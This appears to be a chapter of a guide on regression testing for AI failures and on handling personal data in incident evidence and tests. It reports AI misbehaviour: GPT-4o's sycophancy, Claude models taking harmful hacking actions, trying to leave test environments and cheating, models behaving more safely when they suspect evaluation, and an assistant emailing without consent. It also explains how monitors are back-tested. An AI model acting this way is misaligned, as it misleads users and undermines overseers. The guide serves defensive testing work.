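Most teams can keep costs down by choosing tests according to what changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small frozen suite of core tasks and past failures, which runs whenever the model, the prompt, the retrieval ranking or much of the document collection changes. The suite checks for breaches such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and allows the wording to differ. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Running the shop's refund test 149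 times costs about $3 at two cents a decision, while running a $10 agent scenario as many times costs $1,490.

### The sycophancy test that OpenAI didn't have

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

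OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company launched the update despite some testers' concerns. Offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts before launch, generally showed good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

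The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it judged the model partly by users' ratings. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. If people tend to reward flattery, the preference that helped cause the fault would also improve the model's results in the trial. A regression test needs a measure that isn't distorted by whatever caused the failure.

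OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. More importantly, it made the model's general behaviour a condition of launch, so problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a release as safety risks can. This applies even when the evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. OpenAI also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

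The postmortem doesn't describe the new tests. A simple test would ask the model for its opinion of the same business plan twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who doubts it, and compare the verdicts. The tests also need cases where the user is right and the model should agree. A model that contradicted everyone would be useless to a user who correctly suspects that a medicine is making them ill.

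OpenAI also believes that the problem may have come from combining several changes that each looked beneficial alone. A team that tests each change only when it's ready could miss this, so it also needs to run the full suite on the final combined version, even if each change has already passed its tests.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic built three scenarios with its automated auditor, an internal version of Petri, and added them to its standard pre-release tests. Claude Mythos 5 had done the most harm in a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic's earlier tests had never included that situation.

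The first scenario is the hacking re-creation whose rates differed so much from AISI's. The second gives the model ordinary coding and data tasks that it can't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated test environment. The third imitates parts of the attack on Hugging Face, with deliberately easy steps so that it measures willingness and not skill. Anthropic reports these rates:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the test environment | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
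|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

With 150 runs per model, the 95% intervals in the hacking exercise are about 75% to 87% for Mythos 5, 24% to 39% for Opus 5, and 26% to 41% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 is clearly worse than the two newer models, but the results don't show whether those two differ. These intervals account only for chance variation and assume that the runs are independent.

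Comparing the newer models only with Mythos 5 would also overstate the progress in the first column, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have higher rates than three older models and Sonnet 5. A single overall ranking would hide differences like these. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across the scenarios, but in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the test environment more often, and no production model attacked Hugging Face.

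The column of zeros would mean little by itself, since a broken test could produce the same result. Anthropic could check this because it also ran a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating, and this model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. When a failure comes from another company's model and the old version isn't available, a model trained to misbehave can replace it to show that the test can fail.

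As with the earlier comparison, the rates are better for comparing models than for estimating the risk in real use. Anthropic doesn't know how often real tasks create the same conditions, and says that details of the auditor may affect even how the models rank. It also notes that some models correctly suspected they were in a simulation.

If Anthropic improves the auditor, it will need to rerun a few old models to tell whether the new model or the new auditor changed the result. Anthropic doesn't say what rate of bad behaviour would make a model fail these scenarios. Without that threshold, the company can use the scenarios to learn how a model behaves, but it will have to argue about whether to release the model at the end, when the pressure to launch is greatest.

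Anthropic also plans tests with thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several agents working together. It expects other gaps to remain.

### Back-testing the safeguards

After writing a regression test for the system that failed, a team can also back-test the safeguards around it. This means running a monitor, filter or review tool on the saved incident to see whether it would have caught the problem. Anthropic did this with several of its monitors and filters, and some would have caught incidents that others missed.

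For a fair back-test, the monitor should read the transcript in order, with only the information available at each moment. The team then compares when it first raises an alarm with when the first harmful action occurs. A monitor that fires two hours after the agent has sent the data is useful for the log search but would not have prevented the harm. The back-test should also cover what happens after the alarm. If alarms go to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends, a Saturday incident would continue until Monday.

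The same tool then has to run on ordinary traffic, because a monitor that flags everything will pass any back-test.

One past incident is a small sample, and a monitor that engineers wrote after studying it is almost certain to catch it. The team can create more test cases by resampling the transcript at several points and running the monitor on the new continuations. Withholding one or two incidents from the people who build the monitor gives a better estimate of how well it will work on the next incident.

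### How tests decay

A regression test can keep passing long after it has stopped catching the failure it was written for. The most direct cause is training the model on the test cases. If the shop adds its 15 cases to its fine-tuning data, the model may learn those cases and little else. The shop should keep some variants of the cases in a separate set that is never used in training or prompts, and compare results on the two sets. Incident transcripts are often added to training data routinely, so someone has to deliberately exclude them.

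Training and testing can be hard to keep separate. Anthropic's new hacking scenario has no permitted solution, which makes it similar to the training tasks that reward its models for accepting a legitimate obstacle. Good results could therefore partly reflect familiarity with that kind of task. The training is still worthwhile because it teaches exactly the behaviour that was missing, but the company also needs tests that look quite different.

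Narrow patches cause similar trouble, even without training. Suppose an engineer adds "never say that a refund is on its way" to the prompt. The original case now passes, but the agent tells customers that their money "should arrive soon". A second engineer bans that phrase too. Each patch improves the test results and lengthens the prompt, but the agent still doesn't check whether the tool succeeded. Variants with new wording expose this, so the owner should replace a few variants every few months.

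Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, found that three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate of unsafe behaviour was 24% with such a remark and 39% without. The tasks that prompted these remarks may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that suspecting a test made the model safer.

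A team can track whether its regression cases look artificial by comparing how often the model mentions being tested when it runs the suite and when it handles live traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this comparison for a language model named Beam. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as in real use, but more often in tests designed to trick it into breaking its rules. If the rate in the suite rises with a new model while the rate in live traffic stays the same, the cases have probably started to look artificial.

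The product changes too, so a recorded tool reply may have a format that the real tool no longer uses. The test then checks how the agent handles a situation that can no longer arise. Chawla and Koul's software stops the test and prompts for a new recording if the agent calls a recorded function more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect a change in the order of the calls.

Graders can become less accurate as models improve, because a better model may find a right answer that the grader rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A team that changes a grader should use it to regrade saved transcripts from earlier versions, so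 that it doesn't mistake the grader's effect on scores for an improvement in the system.

Anthropic's course page notes that test cases become less useful for distinguishing between versions as models improve, and that teams have to add new ones from live monitoring. This is a good reason to retire a test of ability but not a regression test, because the team wants a regression test to have a pass rate of nearly 100%. The shop should remove the refund test only if the agent can no longer issue refunds, or if a cheaper test covers the same cause. If cost is the problem, the shop can run the test quarterly instead of nightly. The owner should record why a test was retired, because the person who removes a strange old case often doesn't know about the incident behind it.

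### Evidence on recurrence

Wu's study offers rare evidence on whether checks built after an incident stop it from happening again. It covers 22 incidents over eight weeks in 2026 in one personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu assessed the checks for 15 of these incidents. The checks that existed beforehand could not have fully prevented any of the 15, but those added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the same class of failure in 13 cases.

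Mistakes that Wu's team guarded against with automatic checks of the whole codebase had no recorded recurrences. When a mistake did recur, the team had repaired only the original case. For example, two days after the team repaired a missing line of code in one place, an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight others.

These results are weak evidence for regression tests. Wu designed the system and, with an AI collaborator, classified the incidents and judged the checks. One of the silent failures lasted 60 days, longer than the study, so a failure could have returned without anyone noticing yet. Most of the checks also concerned code and configuration, where a rule can be exact, while a graded test of a model's behaviour has more ways to miss a fault.

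*When AI Fails, What's Next?* analyses 9,705 entries from three public incident databases and records how organisations reportedly responded, but it doesn't establish whether those responses took place or prevented a recurrence.

A suite of old failures is a poor guide to how a new model will behave overall. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast whether several kinds of bad behaviour would become more or less common with each new OpenAI model. Tests made from prompts that had once caused failures predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time for the same behaviours. Both figures cover only kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

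For the replay, Williams and colleagues took real conversations without identifying details, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. This gives a representative sample, and models mention being tested about as rarely as they do in normal use. In one case, though, the prediction was far too low. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one form of cheating 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main reason seems to be that the replay didn't reproduce the live system closely enough.

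The shop needs to test with both old failures and replayed traffic. Rerunning old failures shows whether a known fault has returned under the conditions that bring it out, which a random sample of traffic might not include if the fault is rare. Replaying traffic shows how often faults appear in normal use, including some that nobody has a test for. The shop can use last month's conversations for the replay once it has replaced customers' personal details.

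A team can also collect its own evidence. Anthropic's course page suggests measuring how long each incident takes to become a permanent test, and comparing the regressions that tests catch before release with those that reach users. This comparison is more informative if the team checks every fault that reached users against the suite. The team can then add a test where none existed and repair any test that should have caught the fault.

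## Personal data in incidents, evidence and tests

Saved failures and replayed traffic come from real people's conversations. A customer who asks a pharmacy's AI assistant about ibuprofen may also mention her age, her diagnosis and her mother's name. Some incidents are leaks, and the team has to work out whose data got out and tell those people. In others, the failure is unrelated to privacy, but the team can't reproduce it without reading a conversation that somebody expected to stay private.

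### First steps after a leak

| What happened | First steps | Whom to count | Copies that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user saw another's data | Save the server logs and take the feature offline | Everyone whose data the fault could have shown | Screenshots, misdirected emails |
| Shared chats appeared in search results | Disable the links, then get the listings removed | Owners of the listed chats, and people named in them | Other search engines, web archives |
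| An agent sent data out | End the run, revoke its access, save the tool logs | People described in the data | Recipients' inboxes, the agent's own storage |
| Anyone could open a company's stored files | Close the storage and save its access logs | People in the files, not the number of files | Downloads |
| A model recited private text from its training data | Save the prompt and output, block the text, remove it from the training data | People whose text came from the same source | The weights of every version trained on it |

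Employees can also cause a leak by pasting company data into a public AI app. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) advises companies to verify the exposure, contain it and preserve evidence. An employee who deletes the chat in a panic may destroy the only record of what it contained.

### One user's data shown to another

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories, and OpenAI took the service offline. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the fault. The servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and reused connections to it. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and the next request could pick it up. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, the user received somebody else's information. A change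 at 1 a.m. that day had caused a spike in cancelled requests.

OpenAI found only on closer investigation that the fault might also have exposed the names, email and payment addresses, and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The first symptom of a leak is a poor guide to its extent, so the team should check every kind of data that passes through the faulty component.

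The 1.2% are people whose payment details may have been visible. OpenAI believes the number whose data actually reached someone else is "extremely low", because that required another subscriber to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours. A team should report both numbers, and notify the larger group unless its logs identify who is in the smaller one. OpenAI combined several data sources to identify the affected users and contacted them. It also added checks that cached data belongs to the user requesting it.

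Some privacy failures don't give anyone new access to data. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat used confidential emails in people's Drafts and Sent Items folders, despite a policy that should have excluded them. Customers reported this on January 21 and Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes Microsoft as saying that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, this was an AI incident but probably not a data breach in the legal sense. Outsiders can't judge its size because, as TechInformed points out, the public incident records don't give the number of organisations or emails affected.

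### Shared chats in search results

Chatbots let users share a conversation by creating a web page for it. In 2025, ChatGPT users could also tick a box that let search engines list the page. OpenAI removed the option on July 31, 2025, after people found private conversations through Google. In a statement reproduced in Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT kills Google indexable chats*, OpenAI conceded that the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

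Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through a search, according to The Washington Times (2025). Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reports almost 100,000. If both describe the same episode, Fast Company found less than a twentieth of the total. The company that runs the chatbot can get a more complete count by listing every shared page from its own database and checking which ones search engines have visited.

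Nolan mainly covers a similar case from July 2026, in which Reddit users found that a particular Google search returned a long list of shared Claude chats. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can find it. That may be true, but a person who sends a link to a small group can't control whether a member posts it.

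The case also shows that one safeguard can cancel another. A website can use a robots.txt file to ask search engines not to open a page, and a noindex instruction, sent with the page, to ask them not to list it. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found on July 27 that Claude's shared chats had both. Because Google wasn't allowed to open the pages, it couldn't read the noindex instruction, and it could still list an address it had found elsewhere. Search Engine Journal couldn't establish whether the same settings were in place when the chats first appeared in Google.

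Removing a chat from search results doesn't take it off the web. Nolan found that many of the Claude links still worked after the listings had gone. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* also warns that deleted links may stay in search results for a while. The company should disable the pages first, let search engines read the noindex instruction, and request removal. It also has to contact each search engine, because a page that Google has removed can still appear in other search engines, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*.

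### Agents and open storage

An agent with access to someone's email can leak data about everyone who has written to them. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) describes a personal assistant that sent emails without consent during private testing and continued to access inboxes after users had revoked its access. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so its details need checking. Responders should revoke an agent's access at the email provider, because a switch in the agent's own settings may not work, and then confirm in the provider's logs that requests have stopped. They also have to find out what the agent had already copied, because revoking access doesn't delete those copies.

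Intermediaries that the user may never have heard of hold other copies. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews found 17.6 million exposed files at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' AI models. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), these included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, although nobody has confirmed malicious access. *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that the app Chat & Ask AI exposed hundreds of millions of messages, some from people asking how to kill themselves. A model's provider can delete its own logs within days, but that does not delete the copies these companies hold.

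### Text that a model has learned

Deleting a log doesn't remove its contents from a model that has already trained on it. During training, each passage slightly changes a very large number of weights, and no particular weight holds one customer's message, so there is no obvious part of the model to delete. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages had appeared in only one document.

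The team first has to check that the text came from training. It may have come from the assistant's memory, a retrieved document or a web search, all of which are easier to correct. The team can switch those components off and repeat the prompt. The model may also have invented the text. If the text is a real person's ten-digit phone number, the model is unlikely to have invented it, because a random guess would be right once in ten billion times, or once in ten million given the correct three-digit area code.

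A filter can block the text while the team removes it from the training data and retrains from a version of the model that was never trained on it. Retraining may be cheap for a small fine-tuned model and extremely expensive for a large one. Some "unlearning" methods change the weights to suppress a passage without full retraining, but it is hard to show that no prompt will bring the passage back.

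To count the people affected, the team has to know whose conversations went into which training run. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore considers it essential to track whether user inputs enter training data. Without that record, a company that deletes a customer's account can't tell her which models were trained on her messages.

### When to tell regulators and the people affected

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a reporting duty separate from those in AI laws. It applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR* requires the controller to notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The controller doesn't have to do this if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It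 must explain any delay beyond 72 hours, and it can send information in stages.

A company that handles data on the controller's behalf is a processor, and must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant shows one customer's prescriptions to another because of a fault at the model's provider. The pharmacy is the controller and the provider is probably its processor. If the pharmacy learns of the fault at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, its report is due on Friday morning, even if the provider hasn't finished counting the affected customers.

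The controller must also tell the people concerned, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A stranger's access to a list of prescriptions probably qualifies. The purpose is to let people take precautions, according to the recitals reproduced by Alston & Bird, so the message should describe what happened and recommend what to do. The duty doesn't apply if strong encryption made the data unreadable, or if later measures have removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller must make an equally effective public announcement instead. The authority can order a controller to tell people, according to the text in Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification*.

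The 72-hour reporting deadline may be extended to 96 hours. The European Commission proposed this in the Digital Omnibus, along with a higher risk threshold for reports, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. EU governments backed 96 hours in the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses that no obligation has changed yet. Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so teams should keep planning for 72 hours. Deadlines vary outside the EU. All 50 US states have their own breach laws, and a federal law also covers health records.

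### When privacy slows the diagnosis

Engineers need the exact conversation to reproduce a failure, but privacy law and good practice favour collecting little data and deleting it soon. Anthropic faced this conflict when it investigated the server bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Its internal controls limited how and when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

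Anthropic doesn't estimate how much its privacy controls delayed the diagnosis. Other problems also delayed it, so looser controls might not have brought the fixes much sooner. The company kept the controls and promised better tools for debugging users' reports without sacrificing privacy. It also encouraged users to send examples through a bug command or the thumbs-down button.

This is a good compromise, but feedback, like complaints, misses customers who believe a dangerous answer. The team therefore needs a second route for serious incidents, in which two people approve temporary access to particular conversations and record the reason.

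### Handling sensitive evidence

The team needs a legal basis before anyone opens a user's conversation. Consent is the clearest basis if the feedback button shows users exactly what they will send, including earlier messages and attached files. But users can withdraw consent, and they can't give it for other people they mention. A company may be able to rely on its legitimate interest in fixing a dangerous fault, though health data needs a further justification under EU law. Lawyers should settle the legal basis in advance and define which incidents qualify, because a team with 72 hours to report has little time to debate it.

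The evidence belongs in separate storage that only named investigators can open. The storage should log every file view and export, and a person outside the investigation should read that log. Tickets and chat channels should contain only a case number. If an engineer pastes the conversation into a ticket, everyone with access to the ticket system can read it, and the copy remains there after the original is deleted.

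Most investigators don't need to know who the customer is. The team can replace her name with a random code and keep the list that links codes to names in another store, encrypted with a different key. Only the person who notifies customers needs that key. A plain hash of her phone number is a bad substitute because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds. Even with random codes, the conversation is personal data as long as the company can link it to her.

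Each copy needs a deletion date. The Coalition for Secure AI advises setting retention goals when designing the system. This is better than setting them during an incident, when people tend to want to keep everything. It is reasonable to delete most full conversations after a month but keep flagged ones, a small random sample and records that contain no conversation text for longer. A search for an incident from seven months ago would then cover only part of the evidence.

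A lawsuit can suspend these deletion dates. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Such a legal hold should cover only the records that the case requires, and lawyers should review it regularly, because a hold on all logs keeps indefinitely what would otherwise be deleted after a month. The team should move held records to storage with restricted access and delete them when the hold ends.

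Some business customers pay for zero retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or answers, so it can't produce a reproduction bundle for them. The provider can keep the model version, times, error codes and filter decisions, but the customer has to save the conversation or agree to temporary recording while the fault continues. Zero retention also limits log searches. If these customers generate a fifth of the traffic and failures are equally common in their traffic, even a perfect search of the provider's logs would find only about 80% of the failures.

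Fewer people should have access to transcripts that contain dangerous instructions, even if the transcripts name nobody, because a working attack method or a recipe for a poison is as harmful in an evidence folder as anywhere else. Reports and tests should replace the instructions with a description or a placeholder. AI agents shouldn't have access to the folder, because they may use what they find there, as they did in AISI's exercise.

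### Making a test from a private conversation

A regression test may run for years, long after the team should have deleted the conversation it was based on. The team can redact the conversation, replace its details with invented ones, or write a new conversation with the same cause of failure. It then has to check that the failure still occurs.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, and the assistant wrongly says yes in 14 of 50 runs. The team sends the conversation through an automatic redaction tool and the failure nearly disappears, so it tries other versions inside the restricted storage:

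| Version | Wrong answers in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 14 |
| Redacted automatically, with placeholders such as "[NAME]" | 3 |
| Redacted, with the medicine's brand name restored | 13 |
| Realistic invented details throughout, same medicine | 15 |
| New conversation with a different customer, same medicine | 12 |

If the redaction made no difference, a gap as large as 14 to 3 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The redaction probably removed part of the trigger. The redaction tool had classified the brand name as a surname, and the assistant mostly gave safe advice when the message didn't identify the medicine. A team that ran only the redacted version might have concluded that the fault was rare.

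The redacted version still fails sometimes, but testing with it takes more runs. At a failure rate of 28%, ten runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 6%, it takes 49 runs. Placeholders can also make it obvious to the model that it is being tested.

Fifty runs can't show that the last three versions behave exactly like the original. The difference between 14 and 12 failures, for example, has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. But the rates don't have to match, as long as the team has a version that fails often enough to be useful and for the same reason as the original. The team can check the reason by applying the fix that works on the original. If the invented version still fails, it has a different cause.

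Replacements for personal data have to be consistent across records. If "Ana Sousa" becomes "Rita Lopes" in the chat but "Maria Costa" in the order record, a careful agent may refuse to discuss the order, and the test will no longer reproduce the original failure. Dates should all move by the same number of days, in whole weeks if the day of the week matters. Postcodes, order numbers and misspellings may also affect whether the failure recurs. Sometimes the identifying detail itself triggers the failure. For example, if an assistant can't handle a name with an apostrophe, replacing it with another name that has an apostrophe would preserve the failure.

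### What redaction misses

Automatic redaction can damage a test by removing too much, as it did with the brand name, or expose a customer by missing a real name. Suppose a tool catches 99% of identifying details, its errors are independent, and each conversation contains 20 such details. After redaction, about 180 out of 1,000 conversations would still contain at least one. A person can read every case in a small regression suite, but not a replay of thousands of conversations, so those conversations should stay in restricted storage even after redaction.

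A conversation can identify someone without containing a name. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth could single out 87% of Americans. Free text reveals much more. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to infer personal attributes such as location and income from Reddit users' posts. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and common anonymisation tools offered little protection. Models have improved greatly since then, so a team should assume current models can do at least as well.

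Before a test case leaves restricted storage, the team can have a model that hasn't seen the original conversation infer everything it can about the customer from the test case, and then change the details that reveal who she is. If the only head teacher in a small village asks about a rare disease, changing her name won't hide her identity, but the test may work equally well with an accountant in a city. Writing a new conversation from a description of the incident's cause is usually safer than editing the original line by line, as long as the writer doesn't copy unusual details.

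### Test sets in other companies' hands

A private test set can become a second leak when the team shares it with a vendor. If another company hosts the model, just running the test shares the data. A test that runs 149 times a night sends the same conversation to the host more than 54,000 times a year, and each request may leave a copy in the host's logs. An intermediary such as 302.ai or a contractor who grades the answers may also keep copies.

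The team should send vendors only invented conversations. If a vendor needs the original to diagnose its own fault, the vendor can work inside the team's restricted storage, or the contract can forbid training on the data and set a deletion date. The team can also put a different invented detail in each vendor's copy, such as a street that doesn't exist. If that street later appears on a website or in a model's answer, the team will know whose copy leaked. A leaked case is also a weaker test, because new models may have trained on it.

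The team should keep a list of every copy of each private conversation and every test made from it. If a customer asks a pharmacy to erase her data, someone can then find, for example, the redacted copy that a contractor received in March. A test that uses an invented version of her conversation can stay in the suite if nobody could trace it back to her.
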